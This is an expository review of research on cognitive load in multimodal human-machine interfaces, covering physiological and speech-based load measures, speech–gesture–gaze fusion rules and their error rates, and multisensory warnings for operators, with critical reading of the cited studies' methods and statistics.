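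Machine learning can combine several signals into one estimate of cognitive load, which developers hope to use to adapt interfaces in real time. In *REVELIO*, Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2025) recorded 83 people doing a memory task, driving in a simulator or playing video games. They scored their models by how often a model ranked a high-load sample above a low-load one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Models using heart, skin and other body signals scored up to 0.62, those using facial movements 0.74, those using eye tracking 0.83 and the best combination 0.87. Adding other signals to eye tracking therefore improved the score only a little.

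Some models performed very poorly on activities absent from their training data. A load detector that works in a driving simulator therefore needs new validation before use in a control room. The training labels were levels of task difficulty that the researchers had set in advance. Oppelt and colleagues note that their models estimate the demand of the task, not the load on the person, which can differ widely between a novice and an expert.

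### Speech, gesture and writing

A multimodal interface already records its users' words and movements, so it can look for signs of load without extra sensors. Software can measure pauses, filler sounds such as "uh", speaking rate, sentence length or pen pressure over a few commands. In principle, this gives an estimate of load every minute or so.

The signs of cognitive load in speech are inconsistent. In one study that Zhou and colleagues review, people under load spoke more slowly and stumbled more. Another linked high load to fast speech and flat intonation. During simulated bushfire emergencies, people under high load used more words and longer sentences, although speakers under load can also shorten their sentences to make them easier to plan. A designer therefore cannot assume that a rule from one task holds for another.

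Ruiz found that speech and gesture become less redundant under load, which offers a better measure for multimodal interfaces. Software could score this redundancy as the share of commands in which both channels carry the same content. Ruiz concluded that such features could feasibly measure load, but left their sensitivity and diagnostic value to later work.

A redundancy score also could not show whether adding gesture to a speech-only interface reduced load, because the speech-only version has no gestures to compare with the words. If an interface requires users to both say the valve number and point at the valve, their redundancy reflects that requirement rather than their load. The score would be most useful for following one operator over time on an interface that lets them choose whether to use speech, gesture or both.

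### How far the measures agree

*The power and sensitivity of four core driver workload measures* (McDonnell, Imberger and colleagues, 2021) compared time on task, NASA-TLX, DRT misses and DRT response time in data from 173 drivers and 40 vehicles. The measures correlated only weakly, which suggests that they capture different things. Time on task best distinguished the vehicles, and DRT response time was the least sensitive. However, the study measured DRT misses with a light and response times with a vibration, so the difference between those two measures may partly reflect the difference between looking away and thinking hard.

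Body signals often disagree with workload ratings too. *Measuring and reducing surgical staff stress in a realistic operating room setting* compared skin conductance with six kinds of workload rating under four conditions. The correlations ranged from -0.06 to 0.35, and none was statistically reliable. *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation* (2025) describes earlier comparisons of EEG with NASA-TLX as inconsistent and often contradictory, but notes that researchers still frequently use NASA-TLX to validate EEG scores.

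In *HRV-Based Multimodal Physiological Signal Monitoring Using Wearable Biosensors in Human–Computer Interaction*, Shi, Kuerban and colleagues (2026) asked 36 novices to play *Age of Empires II* while wearing a chest strap. In one test, players gathered wood, either undisturbed or while also training soldiers to fight off an attack. Adding the second task raised their workload total from 22.5 to 36.5. These totals are sums of six raw ratings, so they are not comparable with an average out of 100. Completion time rose from 317 to 355 seconds, but the harder version also required players to finish the fight, so some of the extra time may have been spent on that additional work.

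No HRV measure differed reliably between the two versions. In another test, players had three seconds instead of five to make each decision. Their workload total rose from 20 to 28, but neither HRV nor completion time changed reliably. Many players later said they had settled on a strategy and could decide within three seconds.

Heart rate variability (HRV) correlated with ratings, sometimes in the opposite direction from what was expected. A stress index that software calculated from the heartbeat was lower when players reported more workload, with correlations between -0.34 and -0.40 in the first three tests. Shi and colleagues suggest that the heart may reflect engagement as well as stress, but call this speculative. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the published p-values match 72 data points and the analysis seems to have counted each of the 36 players twice. With 36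 independent points, a correlation has to be above about 0.33 in absolute value to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and several of the reported correlations are below that.

### When ratings and body signals diverge

Physiological sensors measure cognitive load indirectly, so their readings can be objective and still misleading. Skin conductance, for example, records sweating, which heat or embarrassment can also cause. Questionnaire ratings are direct evidence of how hard a person found the task, although they are a poor record of particular moments.

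When a physiological measure and a questionnaire disagree, the experimenter should first check their timing. An HRV score averaged over five minutes may miss a short overload that the user remembers vividly, while EEG may record a spike that the user has forgotten by the time they fill in the questionnaire. The experimenter should then look for differences in light, movement and speech between the conditions, and test whether the signal rises in a task that everybody agrees is hard. If it doesn't, the signal is weak evidence about the interface.

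When the signal passes those checks, performance can help explain the disagreement. If ratings rise while errors and HRV stay level, as with the shorter decision window in the strategy game, people most likely felt the extra demand and coped. They may have less capacity left for a second alarm, which a side task could test. If the body signals rise while ratings and performance stay level, the cause may be excitement or exertion, so a claim of higher cognitive load needs other evidence. If DRT misses rise while users say the interface is easy, a safety engineer should take the misses seriously, because people can fail to notice what they have missed.

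Averaging the measures into one number would hide any disagreement between them. It is better to name the deciding measure before the experiment and report the others alongside it, including those that disagree. Otherwise, with four or five measures to choose from, a manufacturer can nearly always find one that favours its product.

### A fair comparison

Suppose a plant is testing whether adding pointing to a speech interface reduces its technicians' load. Both versions should cover the same valves, give the same information, and use the same confirmation step, speech recogniser and screen brightness. If only the multimodal version highlights the chosen valve, any reduction in load may come from the highlight rather than from pointing.

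Each technician should use both versions, because people differ widely in skill and in how they use rating scales. Half should start with speech alone and half with the multimodal version, so that learning and tiredness do not consistently favour one version. The technicians also need practice. Monk and colleagues had drivers rehearse while parked and again on the road, with practice rounds as long as the test rounds. Practice probably matters more for the multimodal version, because users have to learn both what to say and how to combine words with gestures.

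A low-load task and a high-load task can serve as anchors that give the results a scale. Monk and colleagues used map guidance as the low anchor. For the high anchor, drivers judged spoken sums true or false while remembering a growing list of words. The phone call's miss rate of 43% was about 61% of the way from the low anchor to the high one, which makes it easier to interpret than the percentage alone. In the plant, the low anchor could be watching the valve panel without giving commands. If a measure cannot tell the two anchors apart, its failure to find a difference between the interfaces is not evidence that they impose the same load.

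Recognition errors should stay in the results. Monk and colleagues replaced trials spoiled by lost connections, missed turns or unusual traffic with practice trials. That makes sense for measuring the load of a conversation when nothing goes wrong, but a technician in a plant has to cope when the system misrecognises a command. Repeating a command or cancelling a wrong one is part of the load the interface imposes. An experiment with a hidden human in place of the recogniser, like Oviatt's in 1997, leaves out most of this repair work. The experimenter can publish a second analysis of the error-free trials to show how much of the load comes from repairs.

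The number of participants needed depends on the measure. McDonnell and colleagues estimated that telling vehicles apart would take 10 to 17 people per task with DRT misses but about 89 with DRT response time. Shi and colleagues calculated that they needed 34 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (half the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores). The castle and IntenBot experiments each had 12 people, which gives the same chance only if the difference is about 0.9 standard deviations.

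A small experiment that finds no reliable difference therefore does not show that the two versions are equally demanding. To support that claim, the plant would have to decide beforehand how much extra load it could accept, and then test enough technicians to rule out a larger increase.

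## Combining speech, gesture and gaze into commands

When a technician says "close that valve" and points at it, the words and the gesture reach the software as separate events, often at different times. The fusion program must determine whether they belong to the same command. Its rules affect how often the machine acts by mistake, how often it misses a real command and how long the user waits. Two interfaces with the same microphone and camera can therefore differ in safety and cognitive load.

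### From event to command

*Test of the ICARE platform fusion mechanism* (Dupuy-Chessa, du Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) describes how a pilot marks a point on the ground in FACET, a prototype cockpit for a future French military aircraft. The pilot says "mark" or presses a button on one of the two joysticks that control the aircraft. Trackers follow the position and orientation of the pilot and of the aircraft, and the system combines these data to identify the point the pilot means.

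The software turns these inputs into a command in six steps:

1. *Recognised event*: the speech recogniser reports the word "mark", or the joystick reports a button press.
2. *Timestamp*: the event carries a time.
3. *Confidence*: it also carries a number for how reliable the recognition is.
4. *Temporal window*: the fusion program compares the timestamps of events from different modalities. If they are too far apart, it does not combine them.
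5. *Matching*: the program checks how the events fit together. A "mark" and a target point complete each other, while a spoken "mark" and a button press repeat each other.
6. *Command*: the program sends one marking command, with its target, to the rest of the cockpit software.

Engineers call it late fusion when a system combines speech, gesture and gaze after recognizing them. In *CARE-based fusion*, Serrano and Nigay give the example of a user who points with a finger and says "zoom here".

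Small timing errors can cause large position errors. If an aircraft is flying at 200 metres a second and the program combines the pilot's line of sight with an aircraft position recorded 0.7 seconds later, the mark would land about 140 metres from the intended point. A slow speech recogniser can cause a similar error if the timestamp shows when the recogniser finished, not when the pilot spoke, because the pilot may be looking elsewhere by then.

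When FACET's software joins two complementary inputs, it averages their confidence values, which can overstate the chance that the combined command is right. If the word has a confidence of 0.5 and the target point 0.9, the command gets 0.7. But if those two values were independent probabilities of being right, the chance that both were right would be only 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. A safety check that accepted anything above 0.6 would then let through a command that was more likely wrong than right.

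When two inputs express the same command, the software uses the higher of their two confidence values. Two matching inputs at 0.7 therefore still give 0.7, although their agreement is extra evidence that the pilot intended the command. Engineers who use such values to decide when a machine may act should first check how often commands at each confidence level are correct.

### Accepting either input or requiring both

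In FACET, the pilot can mark a target by saying the word or pressing the button. If the pilot does both within the time window, the software still sends only one command. In CARE terms, the two inputs are equivalent and redundancy is optional. Dupuy-Chessa and colleagues explain that designers could swap in a stricter component that requires both inputs. A button press alone would then do nothing, which protects against accidental commands.

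The effect on errors is easy to calculate if the two recognisers fail independently. Suppose each one detects a command in 2% of the periods when the user gives none, and misses 5% of real commands.

If either input is enough to trigger a command, a false trigger from either recogniser becomes a false trigger for the system, at a rate of 1 − (0.98 × 0.98), or 3.96%. The system misses a command only when both recognisers miss it, which happens 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the time.

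If the system requires both inputs, a false trigger needs two simultaneous mistakes, so the rate is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. But missing either input now loses the command, so the miss rate rises to 1 − (0.95 × 0.95), or 9.75%.

The table applies these rates to a shift with 1,000 periods in which the user gives no command and 100 real commands.

| Rule | False-trigger rate | Miss rate | False commands in the shift | Missed commands in the shift |
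|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recogniser | 2% | 5% | 20 | 5 |
| Either of two | 3.96% | 0.25% | About 40 | Fewer than 1 |
| Both of two | 0.04% | 9.75% | Fewer than 1 | About 10 |

The better rule depends on whether a missed command or a false one does more harm. A technician usually notices when a valve has not moved and can repeat the command, and the chance that the system misses it twice in a row is about 1%. A valve that closes without a command may do damage before anybody notices, so requiring both inputs makes sense for valves. Accepting either input makes more sense for an emergency stop, because a missed command could kill someone and a false one usually only causes a delay.

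These figures are too optimistic if the recognisers tend to fail together, as when an operator chatting to a colleague says a command word and waves a hand at the same moment.

A longer temporal window also produces more false commands. Suppose each recogniser produces six spurious events an hour, at random times. The expected number of accidental pairs per hour is 2 × 6 × 6 × the window in hours. If the program pairs events up to one second apart, this is 0.02 an hour, or one false command every 50 hours. With a four-second window, it is one every 12.5 hours.

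A very short window would break up real commands, because people often do not speak and point at the same time. In the first IntenBot experiment, six of the 12 participants told Liu and colleagues that they looked or pointed after speaking. One was used to saying "Bring me that" before pointing. This habit may also explain why participants finished no sooner when they could point instead of describing details, even though they used fewer words.

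IntenBot avoids the problem by having the user control the timing. The user touches a button on a ring to start recording speech, presses it to capture gaze and finger direction, and lifts the thumb to finish. The software no longer has to infer which events belong together, but the user has to keep a hand free for the ring, which a surgeon or a technician carrying tools may not be able to do.

### Eager and lazy fusion

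When either input is enough, the software also needs a rule for when to act. Dupuy-Chessa and colleagues describe two strategies. An eager program passes on the first event immediately and then ignores any repeat. A lazy program waits for a timer to run out and then passes on the event with the highest confidence.

Suppose the timer lasts one second, and the pilot presses the button while saying "mark". The button press registers at once, but the speech recogniser takes 0.7 seconds to report the word. An eager program marks the target immediately and ignores the word when it arrives. A lazy program marks the target after one second, even when the pilot uses only the button, because a word might follow. If the recogniser took 1.3 seconds, the word would arrive after the timer had expired and could produce a second mark under either strategy.

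The lazy strategy offers limited safety, although Dupuy-Chessa and colleagues call it safe and the eager strategy efficient. If the recogniser misrecognises a radio message as "mark" and no button press follows, a lazy program still sends the false command a second later. To prevent this, designers would have to set a minimum confidence or require both inputs.

Eager fusion suits actions that are easy to undo. A plant's interface could highlight a valve as soon as it received the first input, then wait for the timer to run out before closing the valve. The technician would get immediate feedback and a short time to cancel.

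### How one input can correct another

Fusion can also correct a command that one recogniser got wrong. Each recogniser usually produces a ranked list of guesses, and the fusion program can discard any guess that fits nothing on the other's list. Researchers call this *mutual disambiguation*.

In *Mutual disambiguation of recognition errors in a multimodal architecture*, Oviatt (1999) tested mutual disambiguation on more than 2,000 commands that native and accented speakers of English gave by voice and pen to QuickSet, a map system for managing simulated floods and fires. *Taming Recognition Errors with a Multimodal Interface*, a later article about this research, describes a user who said "zoom out" and drew a tick. The speech recogniser ranked "zoom out" fourth. Its top three guesses made sense only with a circle or a question mark, and the gesture recogniser had listed neither, so the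 program discarded those guesses and zoomed out.

The study had 16 participants, half of them native speakers. Mutual disambiguation accounted for one in eight of the commands the system interpreted correctly, and the error rate for speech was 41% lower than when the system processed speech alone. The speech recogniser performed 9.5% worse for accented speakers than for native speakers, but mutual disambiguation corrected 15% of accented speakers' commands, against 8.5% for native speakers. As a result, the multimodal system interpreted both groups' commands about equally well.

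In a second experiment, 22 native speakers gave half their commands in a quiet room and half while walking through a cafeteria. Mutual disambiguation corrected more commands in the cafeteria (16%) than in the quiet room (9.5%). Speech recognition was 10% worse in the cafeteria, and the combined system was still 8% worse. Fusion cut errors by 35% with the handheld computer's built-in microphone but only by 19% with a noise-cancelling one, which presumably left fewer errors to correct.

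These results show what fusion added to commands that people had already given with voice and pen, but not how well the same people would have done with speech alone, when they would have had to put the whole command into words. Speech recognition has also improved greatly since 1999, so a system built now should have fewer recognition errors for fusion to correct.

Mutual disambiguation works only if the inputs can rule out each other's mistakes. On a pipe rack, everything near the technician's finger may be a valve, so the word "valve" doesn't narrow the choice. Saying the valve's number would help more. If the recogniser could not tell "five" from "nine", the pointing gesture would show which valve the technician meant, provided the two were far apart.

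Users also correct errors themselves. *Taming Recognition Errors with a Multimodal Interface* reports that people tend to write a foreign surname instead of saying it, and to switch modality when the system misunderstands them. Switching helps because words that sound alike may look quite different in handwriting.

IntenBot uses a looser form of mutual disambiguation. It instructs a language model to prioritize speech over gaze and pointing, which rank equally. In a pilot test, Liu and colleagues found that their wide angles for gaze and pointing took in too many objects. They therefore gave priority to objects within 2.8 degrees of the gaze or 8 degrees of the finger, and kept the wider ranges as a fallback. The model can then interpret a careless gesture, but unlike with QuickSet's rules, an engineer can't list in advance which combinations it will accept.

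### Commands the user did not intend

People look at things and move their hands all day without meaning to operate anything, so an interface that treats every glance or gesture as a command will often act by mistake. Researchers call this the Midas touch problem, after the king who turned everything he touched to gold.

One remedy is a dwell time, a set period for which the user must hold a gaze or gesture. *Electroencephalogram-Based Analysis of Monomodal and Multimodal Interaction in Mixed Reality Games* (Paranthaman, Bajaj and LaMont, 2026) describes a headset game in which players destroy an alien by keeping a marker on it for two seconds. The paper calls this gaze input, although the marker follows the player's head and not the eyes. The second level adds friendly characters, and players lose five points if they keep the marker on one for too long.

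*Using Gesture and Speech to Control Surgical Lighting Systems* (Zargham, Reinschluessel and colleagues, 2025) describes operating-theatre lights designed to prevent accidental commands by speech or gesture. The lights respond to speech only after someone says "Hey, light!" To use a gesture, the surgeon holds a particular hand shape for 1.5 seconds until a sound confirms the system has recognised it.

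The hold adds little time overall. In an 81-minute liver operation that Zargham and colleagues observed, staff adjusted the lights 21 times, so a hold for every adjustment would have added about 32 seconds. But the delay could matter in an emergency such as heavy bleeding. Two surgical experts who tried a virtual version thought the system was too slow and error-prone for such cases.

Several people's hands may also be near the wound. A later version of the system followed only hands in blue gloves, although blood on the gloves could interfere with this. One participant still wanted a spoken command to turn off hand tracking.

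Another remedy is to use gaze only to select an object, never to trigger a command. In *TriControl*, an experimental workstation from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), an air traffic controller selects an aircraft by looking at it, chooses the type of command with a touchscreen gesture and speaks the value. For example, to slow a plane to 180 knots, the controller looks at its label, swipes left and says "one eight zero". The system highlights an aircraft after a glance of only 20 milliseconds, but sends nothing until the controller has supplied all three parts and tapped the screen to confirm. The selection locks once the gesture or speech begins, so the controller can then look away.

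In trials, controllers still entered some wrong commands despite the confirmation tap. The researchers attributed these errors mostly to misrecognised speech and to taps that the system had misread as confirmation.

### When users have to combine inputs

TriControl makes the controller use all three modalities for every command. DLR tested it in April 2017 with 14 air traffic controllers in Langen, Germany. After about 15 minutes of training, they spent 30 minutes directing simulated traffic into Düsseldorf. The researchers compared them with 12 controllers who had earlier handled similar traffic the usual way, by speaking to pilots over the radio and entering the commands with a mouse.

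TriControl was slower, averaging 5.4 seconds per command against 4.7, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.09). The researchers then examined a best case, counting only commands that needed no correction and were given in the second half of the session by native German speakers, whose accent the recogniser was designed for. Here TriControl took 4.2 seconds, against 5.0 for conventional commands given one at a time, and the difference was just significant (p = 0.049).

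The best case is a reasonable estimate of what TriControl might achieve with more practice and a better recogniser, but it is not a fair measure of how the system performed, because controllers also have to correct errors in real work. The conventional times also covered more of the job. They included speaking to the pilot, whereas TriControl's times stopped before the system would have sent the command to the aircraft.

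DLR says TriControl reduces both the time needed to start a command and the controller's workload. The 2017 trial did not measure workload, and its overall result for command times does not support the claim about speed. One participant complained of having to check whether the system had carried out commands instead of watching the traffic. Another DLR publication, *Multimodale Mensch-Maschine-Interaktionstechnologien an Lotsenarbeitsplätzen*, describes such technologies as ready for operational use, citing realistic laboratory tests and some evaluation on operational data. A system that passes such tests can still be harder to use than a radio and a mouse.

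Paranthaman and colleagues measured workload in ten people from a university who played four games on a HoloLens 2, a headset that adds virtual objects to the user's view of the room. Three games each used one type of input (gaze, speech or gesture), and the fourth required all three. Players rated the combined game as more mentally demanding, physically demanding, rushed and effortful than the gaze or speech game. Its ratings did not differ reliably from those of the gesture game.

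Those ratings cannot isolate the burden of combining inputs, because each condition was a different game. The speech game was rock, paper, scissors. In the combined game, players named a spell, aimed it at an enemy, pinched their fingers to fire, carried a sword to a dragon and hid from its flames behind virtual rocks. The combined game would probably be more tiring than rock, paper, scissors with any controls. The gesture game also involved walking and reaching, which may be why it scored about the same as the combined one.

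The brain recordings have a similar weakness. An EEG headset with five electrodes recorded stronger signals in every frequency band during the gesture and combined games. That includes alpha waves, which usually weaken under cognitive load, so the rise may partly reflect the players' movements. Paranthaman and colleagues cleaned the recordings but acknowledge that movement may still have affected them.

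### When users can choose

IntenBot offers a better comparison because the same people did the same kinds of tasks with each method. Combining inputs freely was less mentally demanding than using voice alone. It also did better than the trained method, pointing while saying as little as possible, and took less time overall than that method.

Participants' comments help explain the difference. With the trained method, eight of the 12 struggled to indicate objects that were behind them or in another room. When they could choose, they could describe such objects instead. Half the participants also doubted that the system would understand such short commands, and one said this doubt added to the mental load even when the system did understand.

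However, the training made participants both combine inputs and speak unnaturally briefly. To separate the effects of these two changes, researchers would need a version in which people had to point but could say as much as they liked. Participants were also all in their twenties and used a virtual home, so the result may not hold for older technicians in a noisy plant.

The free method was most useful when participants were already talking to someone. They rated voice alone as less adaptable to such situations than the free method because they had to interrupt the conversation to give a full spoken command. An operator on the radio during an emergency would have the same problem.

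In the surgical-lighting study, participants could usually do each task with either speech or gestures, so they were mostly choosing between the two. Zargham and colleagues first tested the system with six surgical experts in virtual reality. The experts did the tasks once with speech and once with gestures, and in the last round they could use either. The table shows how many chose each.

| Task | Speech | Gesture |
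|---|---|---|
| Switching the light on or off | 5 | 1 |
| Positioning the beam | 1 | 5 |
| Setting the brightness | 3 | 3 |
| Setting the size of the lit area | 0 | 6 |
| Saving or loading a setting | 4 | 2 |

Twelve more people, eleven surgeons or surgical assistants and one medical student, then tried a real set of ceiling lights in a laboratory. They could choose a modality in every round. By the last round, they had settled into a similar pattern, using speech for switching and saved settings and gestures for positioning. Five said speech was unsuitable for moving the beam, which required commands such as "20 centimetres left". Nine of the 12 could imagine using the system regularly.

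This is good evidence about which modality surgeons prefer for which task, but not about cognitive load. The study did not compare the system with lamps moved by hand, and it used interviews and observation instead of a workload scale. Preferences can also be a poor guide to performance. In an endoscope-control experiment cited by Zargham and colleagues, most participants thought voice control was the quickest method, although it was slower than both a touch panel and a human assistant.

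Touch may sometimes be easier than speech. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (Bassi, Orso and colleagues, 2025) reviews 46 studies of cobots, robots designed to work beside people. Only 61 of the 1,031 participants were identified as workers. The review reports that touch controls produced a lower cognitive workload than speech, but this comes from a single 2020 study. The finding is plausible because a button needs no speech recogniser and the user can see the available commands. This finding does not show whether people would do better still using touch and speech together.

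### The role of recognition errors and the task

Recognition errors can cancel out the benefit of adding a second or third modality. When each part of a command comes from a different modality, the system has to recognise every part correctly. If TriControl recognised each of the three parts correctly 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would recognise the whole command correctly about 86% of the time. At 99% per part, that would rise to about 97%.

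In the 2017 trial, controllers made 0.62 gesture or voice corrections per command in the first 15 minutes and 0.55 in the next 15. German speakers corrected their speech half as often as the others, and their commands were 1.7 seconds shorter. Nine of the 14 participants were native German speakers. If these nine were the group compared, their commands must have averaged about 4.8 seconds, almost the same as the 4.7 seconds for the conventional method. Trouble with accents could therefore account for nearly all of TriControl's overall delay, but it would not explain why TriControl was no faster even for German speakers.

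IntenBot had similar trouble. In the first experiment, the nine instructions that the system produced included the right one in only 73.6% of trials. All 12 participants were non-native speakers of English, and mispronounced or misheard words caused 73% of the errors. After Liu and colleagues corrected these errors and a fault in how the system split up longer tasks, the right instruction was included in 95.4% of trials. In the second experiment, participants spoke their native language and the system translated it. The reduction in mental demand from free combination therefore comes from a test in which the researchers had already dealt with the largest source of errors.

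Practice also makes a difference. In the TriControl trial, a third of the controllers overlapped speech and gestures more than anyone in the conventional group did. Others paused between steps, which took longer than doing them together. Older participants in particular found the modalities hard to coordinate. The 30-minute session was too short to show whether they would have caught up with more practice.

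The task probably explains much of the remaining difference. Surgeons used gestures to move a beam of light, whose position is awkward to describe in words but easy to adjust by eye. A TriControl swipe replaces a word such as "descend", which a trained controller can say in well under a second, so the gesture can save little time. Adding gesture to speech is most likely to help when the user needs to show a place, a size or a movement, as in Oviatt's map tasks. For choosing from a short list of known commands, a single button or word may be easier, and it gives the system fewer ways to fail.

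## Warnings and feedback through several senses

An operator supervising a machine needs to know when something goes wrong, often while looking elsewhere. The interface can flash a light, sound a tone, speak or vibrate, and designers often combine two of these, hoping the operator will notice at least one. How well this works depends on how the signals relate to each other.

Suppose the pressure in a pipe rises too high. In CARE terms, a buzzer and a lamp that both mean "high pressure" are redundant. A vibration that shows the technician where to look and a screen that names the valve to close are complementary. If a spoken reminder about a filter change starts during the alarm, it is a competing signal.

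### What a second signal does

A warning sent through two senses gives the operator two chances to notice it. Suppose someone takes either 500 or 700 milliseconds to respond to a buzzer, with equal probability, and the same is true of a vibration. The average for either one alone is 600 milliseconds. Now suppose both start together and the person responds to whichever they notice first, which psychologists call a race model. The response then takes 700 milliseconds only when both reactions are slow. If the two reaction times are independent, that happens a quarter of the time, so the average falls to 550 milliseconds.

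Gaillet, Suied and colleagues (2025), in *Auditory–tactile presentation accelerates target detection in a multitasking situation*, found that people responded faster to a sound and a vibration together than to either alone. They analysed data from 21 people who kept a cursor on target, watched gauges, managed tanks and answered radio calls, as a pilot might. The participants also pulled a trigger whenever they heard a burst of noise, felt a vibration at the waist, or both. On average, they took 599 milliseconds to respond to the sound, 626 to the vibration and 548 to both together. The spread of response times was consistent with a race, in which people process the two signals separately and respond to whichever they detect first.

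Performance on the piloting tasks did not change reliably with the type of signal. When participants had nothing else to do, they responded no faster to sound and vibration together than to sound alone, so adding vibration helped only when they were busy. It made no difference whether the sound and vibration came from the same side of the body or opposite sides. But participants only had to notice the signal, and a pilot who had to turn towards it might well be slower if the sound and vibration came from opposite sides.

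Complementary signals can save more time because they shorten the search. In *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi-sensory cues*, Hancock, Mercado and colleagues (2013) put 60 US Military Academy cadets in front of three screens showing a chat room, a driver's view of a road and a map. The cadets had to click when a target appeared, such as a message from a particular sender. In three of the four conditions, a cue indicated which screen had the target. The cue was a vibration on the left, middle or right of the body, a tone from a speaker under the screen, or both.

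| Cue | Response time | Misses | False alarms | NASA-TLX score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.41 s | 2.33 | 3.00 | 35.6 |
| Vibration | 1.94 s | 1.67 | 1.56 | 24.6 |
| Tone | 2.12 s | 0.55 | 0.78 | 23.1 |
| Both | 1.93 s | 0.33 | 0.67 | 21.3 |

Either cue, or both together, made the cadets much faster and lowered their workload. Using both brought no statistically reliable improvement over using one, although the cadets liked having both best. The second cue may still have had a modest benefit, because the analysis seems to have treated each cadet's four scores as coming from four different people. This usually makes small differences harder to detect. The cues were also never wrong, unlike most real alarms.

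Competing signals can hide each other. Lu (2014), in *Tactile and Crossmodal Change Blindness and its Implications for Display Design*, describes research in which people were likely to miss the second of two unrelated cues when the cues reached different senses 50 to 100 milliseconds apart. People also miss changes in a vibration pattern when another vibration starts at the same moment. Pressing a button or turning a steering wheel can also make people miss these changes, which matters for controls that signal by vibrating, such as a joystick or wheel.

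A competing signal can also worsen performance on the ongoing task. In the experiments in *Cross-Modal Distraction by Deviance*, unexpected changes in sounds or vibrations made people worse at a visual task, even though the changes were irrelevant to it. Presenting a signal through a different sense from the main task therefore does not prevent distraction.

### Wind warnings for drone operators

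In *Multimodal feedback enhances human belief updating performance and reduces cognitive load*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested signals for a hazard that is hard to see. Thirty people, most with little drone experience, wore a virtual-reality headset and supervised an autonomous drone flying through a model of part of Manhattan. They had to press a button whenever they noticed the wind change, and they could switch the drone between cautious, balanced and aggressive modes.

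Each participant tried four versions of the interface in random order. The correctness score in the table runs from 0 to 1.

| Condition | How the participant learned about the wind | Average reaction time | Average correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Panel of wind readings | 3.23 s | 0.17 |
| Visual | Panel and added wind graphics | 2.61 s | 0.24 |
| Haptic | Vibrating suit, without the panel | 1.67 s | 0.22 |
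| Multimodal | Panel, graphics and suit | 1.08 s | 0.43 |

The suit vibrated on the side the wind came from, and more strongly in stronger wind. The vibration was continuous, so participants had to notice when it changed and not just when it started.

Participants reacted about 2.2 seconds sooner with the multimodal version than with the control panel. A drone flying at 10 metres a second would cover more than 21 metres in that time. The difference in reaction time was statistically significant, as was the smaller one between the multimodal and haptic versions, but the other four comparisons were not. According to the paper's discussion, the visual version was significantly slower than the haptic one, but the reported test shows no significant difference between them (p = 0.388).

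The reaction times leave out missed changes, because Sun and colleagues counted a response only if it came within four seconds. They argue that the control condition almost certainly had the highest miss rate of the four conditions, so its average reaction time looks better than it should. They also describe a long tail of slow responses in that condition, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.23 seconds and a four-second limit.

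The researchers scored correctness as the share of button presses that came within four seconds after a wind change, calculated over a moving four-second span and averaged over time. The wind changed about every 20 seconds, so someone pressing at random would score about 0.20. Participants did about as well as chance with the control, visual and haptic versions. They did clearly better only with the multimodal version, where the average score was still below 0.5.

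The scoring may explain some of these low values. The researchers counted only scheduled, citywide wind changes, but buildings also deflect the wind. A participant who correctly felt the wind shift as the drone rounded a corner may have lost points for reporting the change. When a log was incomplete, the researchers reconstructed the schedule by assuming evenly spaced changes, although they describe the intervals as random. They report that this did not alter their main conclusions.

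The two measures of cognitive load gave different results. On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, participants rated the control version worst and the multimodal version best on all six scales. They rated the haptic version less mentally demanding than the control, but an eye-tracking index that combined pupil size, gaze movement and blinking was highest for the haptic version. The multimodal version did not differ reliably from the control or visual versions on this index. The paper's title claims that multimodal feedback reduces cognitive load, but only the questionnaire supports that claim when the comparison is with the control version.

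Sun and colleagues suggest that working out what the vibrations meant took effort that participants did not notice. This is plausible, and correctness in the haptic condition tended to be lower when the index was higher. However, participants in that condition had no wind panel to look at, so their eyes may have wandered more, and the index would register some of that movement as load. Separate results for pupils, gaze and blinks would help distinguish the two explanations.

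The experiment also had no condition that combined the control panel and the suit without the added graphics, so it cannot show whether the multimodal version did better because it engaged two senses or because it gave participants more help overall. The participants were mostly under 31, and the simulated streets had no cars, pedestrians or wind noise. An experienced operator on an eight-hour shift might benefit more from the vibrations, or might tire of them and stop noticing them.

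### Faster alerts and the cost to the main task

Sun and colleagues report how quickly people noticed the wind, but not whether they supervised the drone better. In Hancock and colleagues' experiment, participants' only task was to find the targets. Neither study can show whether responding faster to an alert makes people do worse at their other work.

One meta-analysis pooled 29 studies of people controlling simulated vehicles while another task interrupted them. People handled the interrupting task better when it was presented by sound instead of on a screen, but they generally did not control the vehicle any better. Presenting the task by both sound and sight helped when people had to notice something, locate it or understand a spoken message accurately. But it slowed their responses to spoken messages, and it also did worse when the two visual displays were far apart.

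These results only partly fit multiple resource theory. Under the theory, moving a message from sight to hearing should leave more visual capacity for driving, but driving performance usually stayed the same. Drivers may protect their steering whichever sense the message uses, as they seemed to in Horrey and Wickens's simulator study. Designers would need to test separately whether a spoken alert improves driving as well as response time.

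In *A Meta-Analysis of Vibrotactile and Visual Information Displays for Improving Task Performance*, Prewett, Elliott and colleagues (2012) pooled 45 studies and found that adding vibration to a task or to existing visual cues improved performance. Vibration also worked as a replacement for visual alerts, but not for visual directions. A vibrating wristband can therefore tell a technician that a valve needs attention, but a map would better show which one.

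The benefit also seems to depend on how busy people are. In pooled comparisons, the average gain from adding tactile feedback to visual feedback was 0.38 standard deviations overall and 0.84 when workload was high. Gaillet and colleagues' participants also benefited from a second sense only while doing the piloting tasks. Testing people who have nothing else to do could therefore underestimate how much a second signal helps in a busy cockpit.

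High workload also limits how much a signal can convey. In *Supporting Interruption Management and Multimodal Interface Design*, Lu cites a set of three meta-analyses (Lu, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) to support the point that vibrations can't be as complex as sights or sounds. The drone suit may have come close to that limit, because its vibrations changed continuously and encoded both wind direction and strength.

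Stronger signals work better up to a point. Lee and Spence (2008), in *Assessing the benefits of multimodal feedback on dual-task performance under demanding conditions*, gave people feedback from a touch screen while they did a second demanding task. Feedback in two or three senses improved performance compared with visual feedback alone, and the benefit grew as the signals became more intense. But a strong signal is hard to ignore even when it is unimportant. In *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, interruptions such as answering a telephone reduced people's awareness of the traffic in a simulation.

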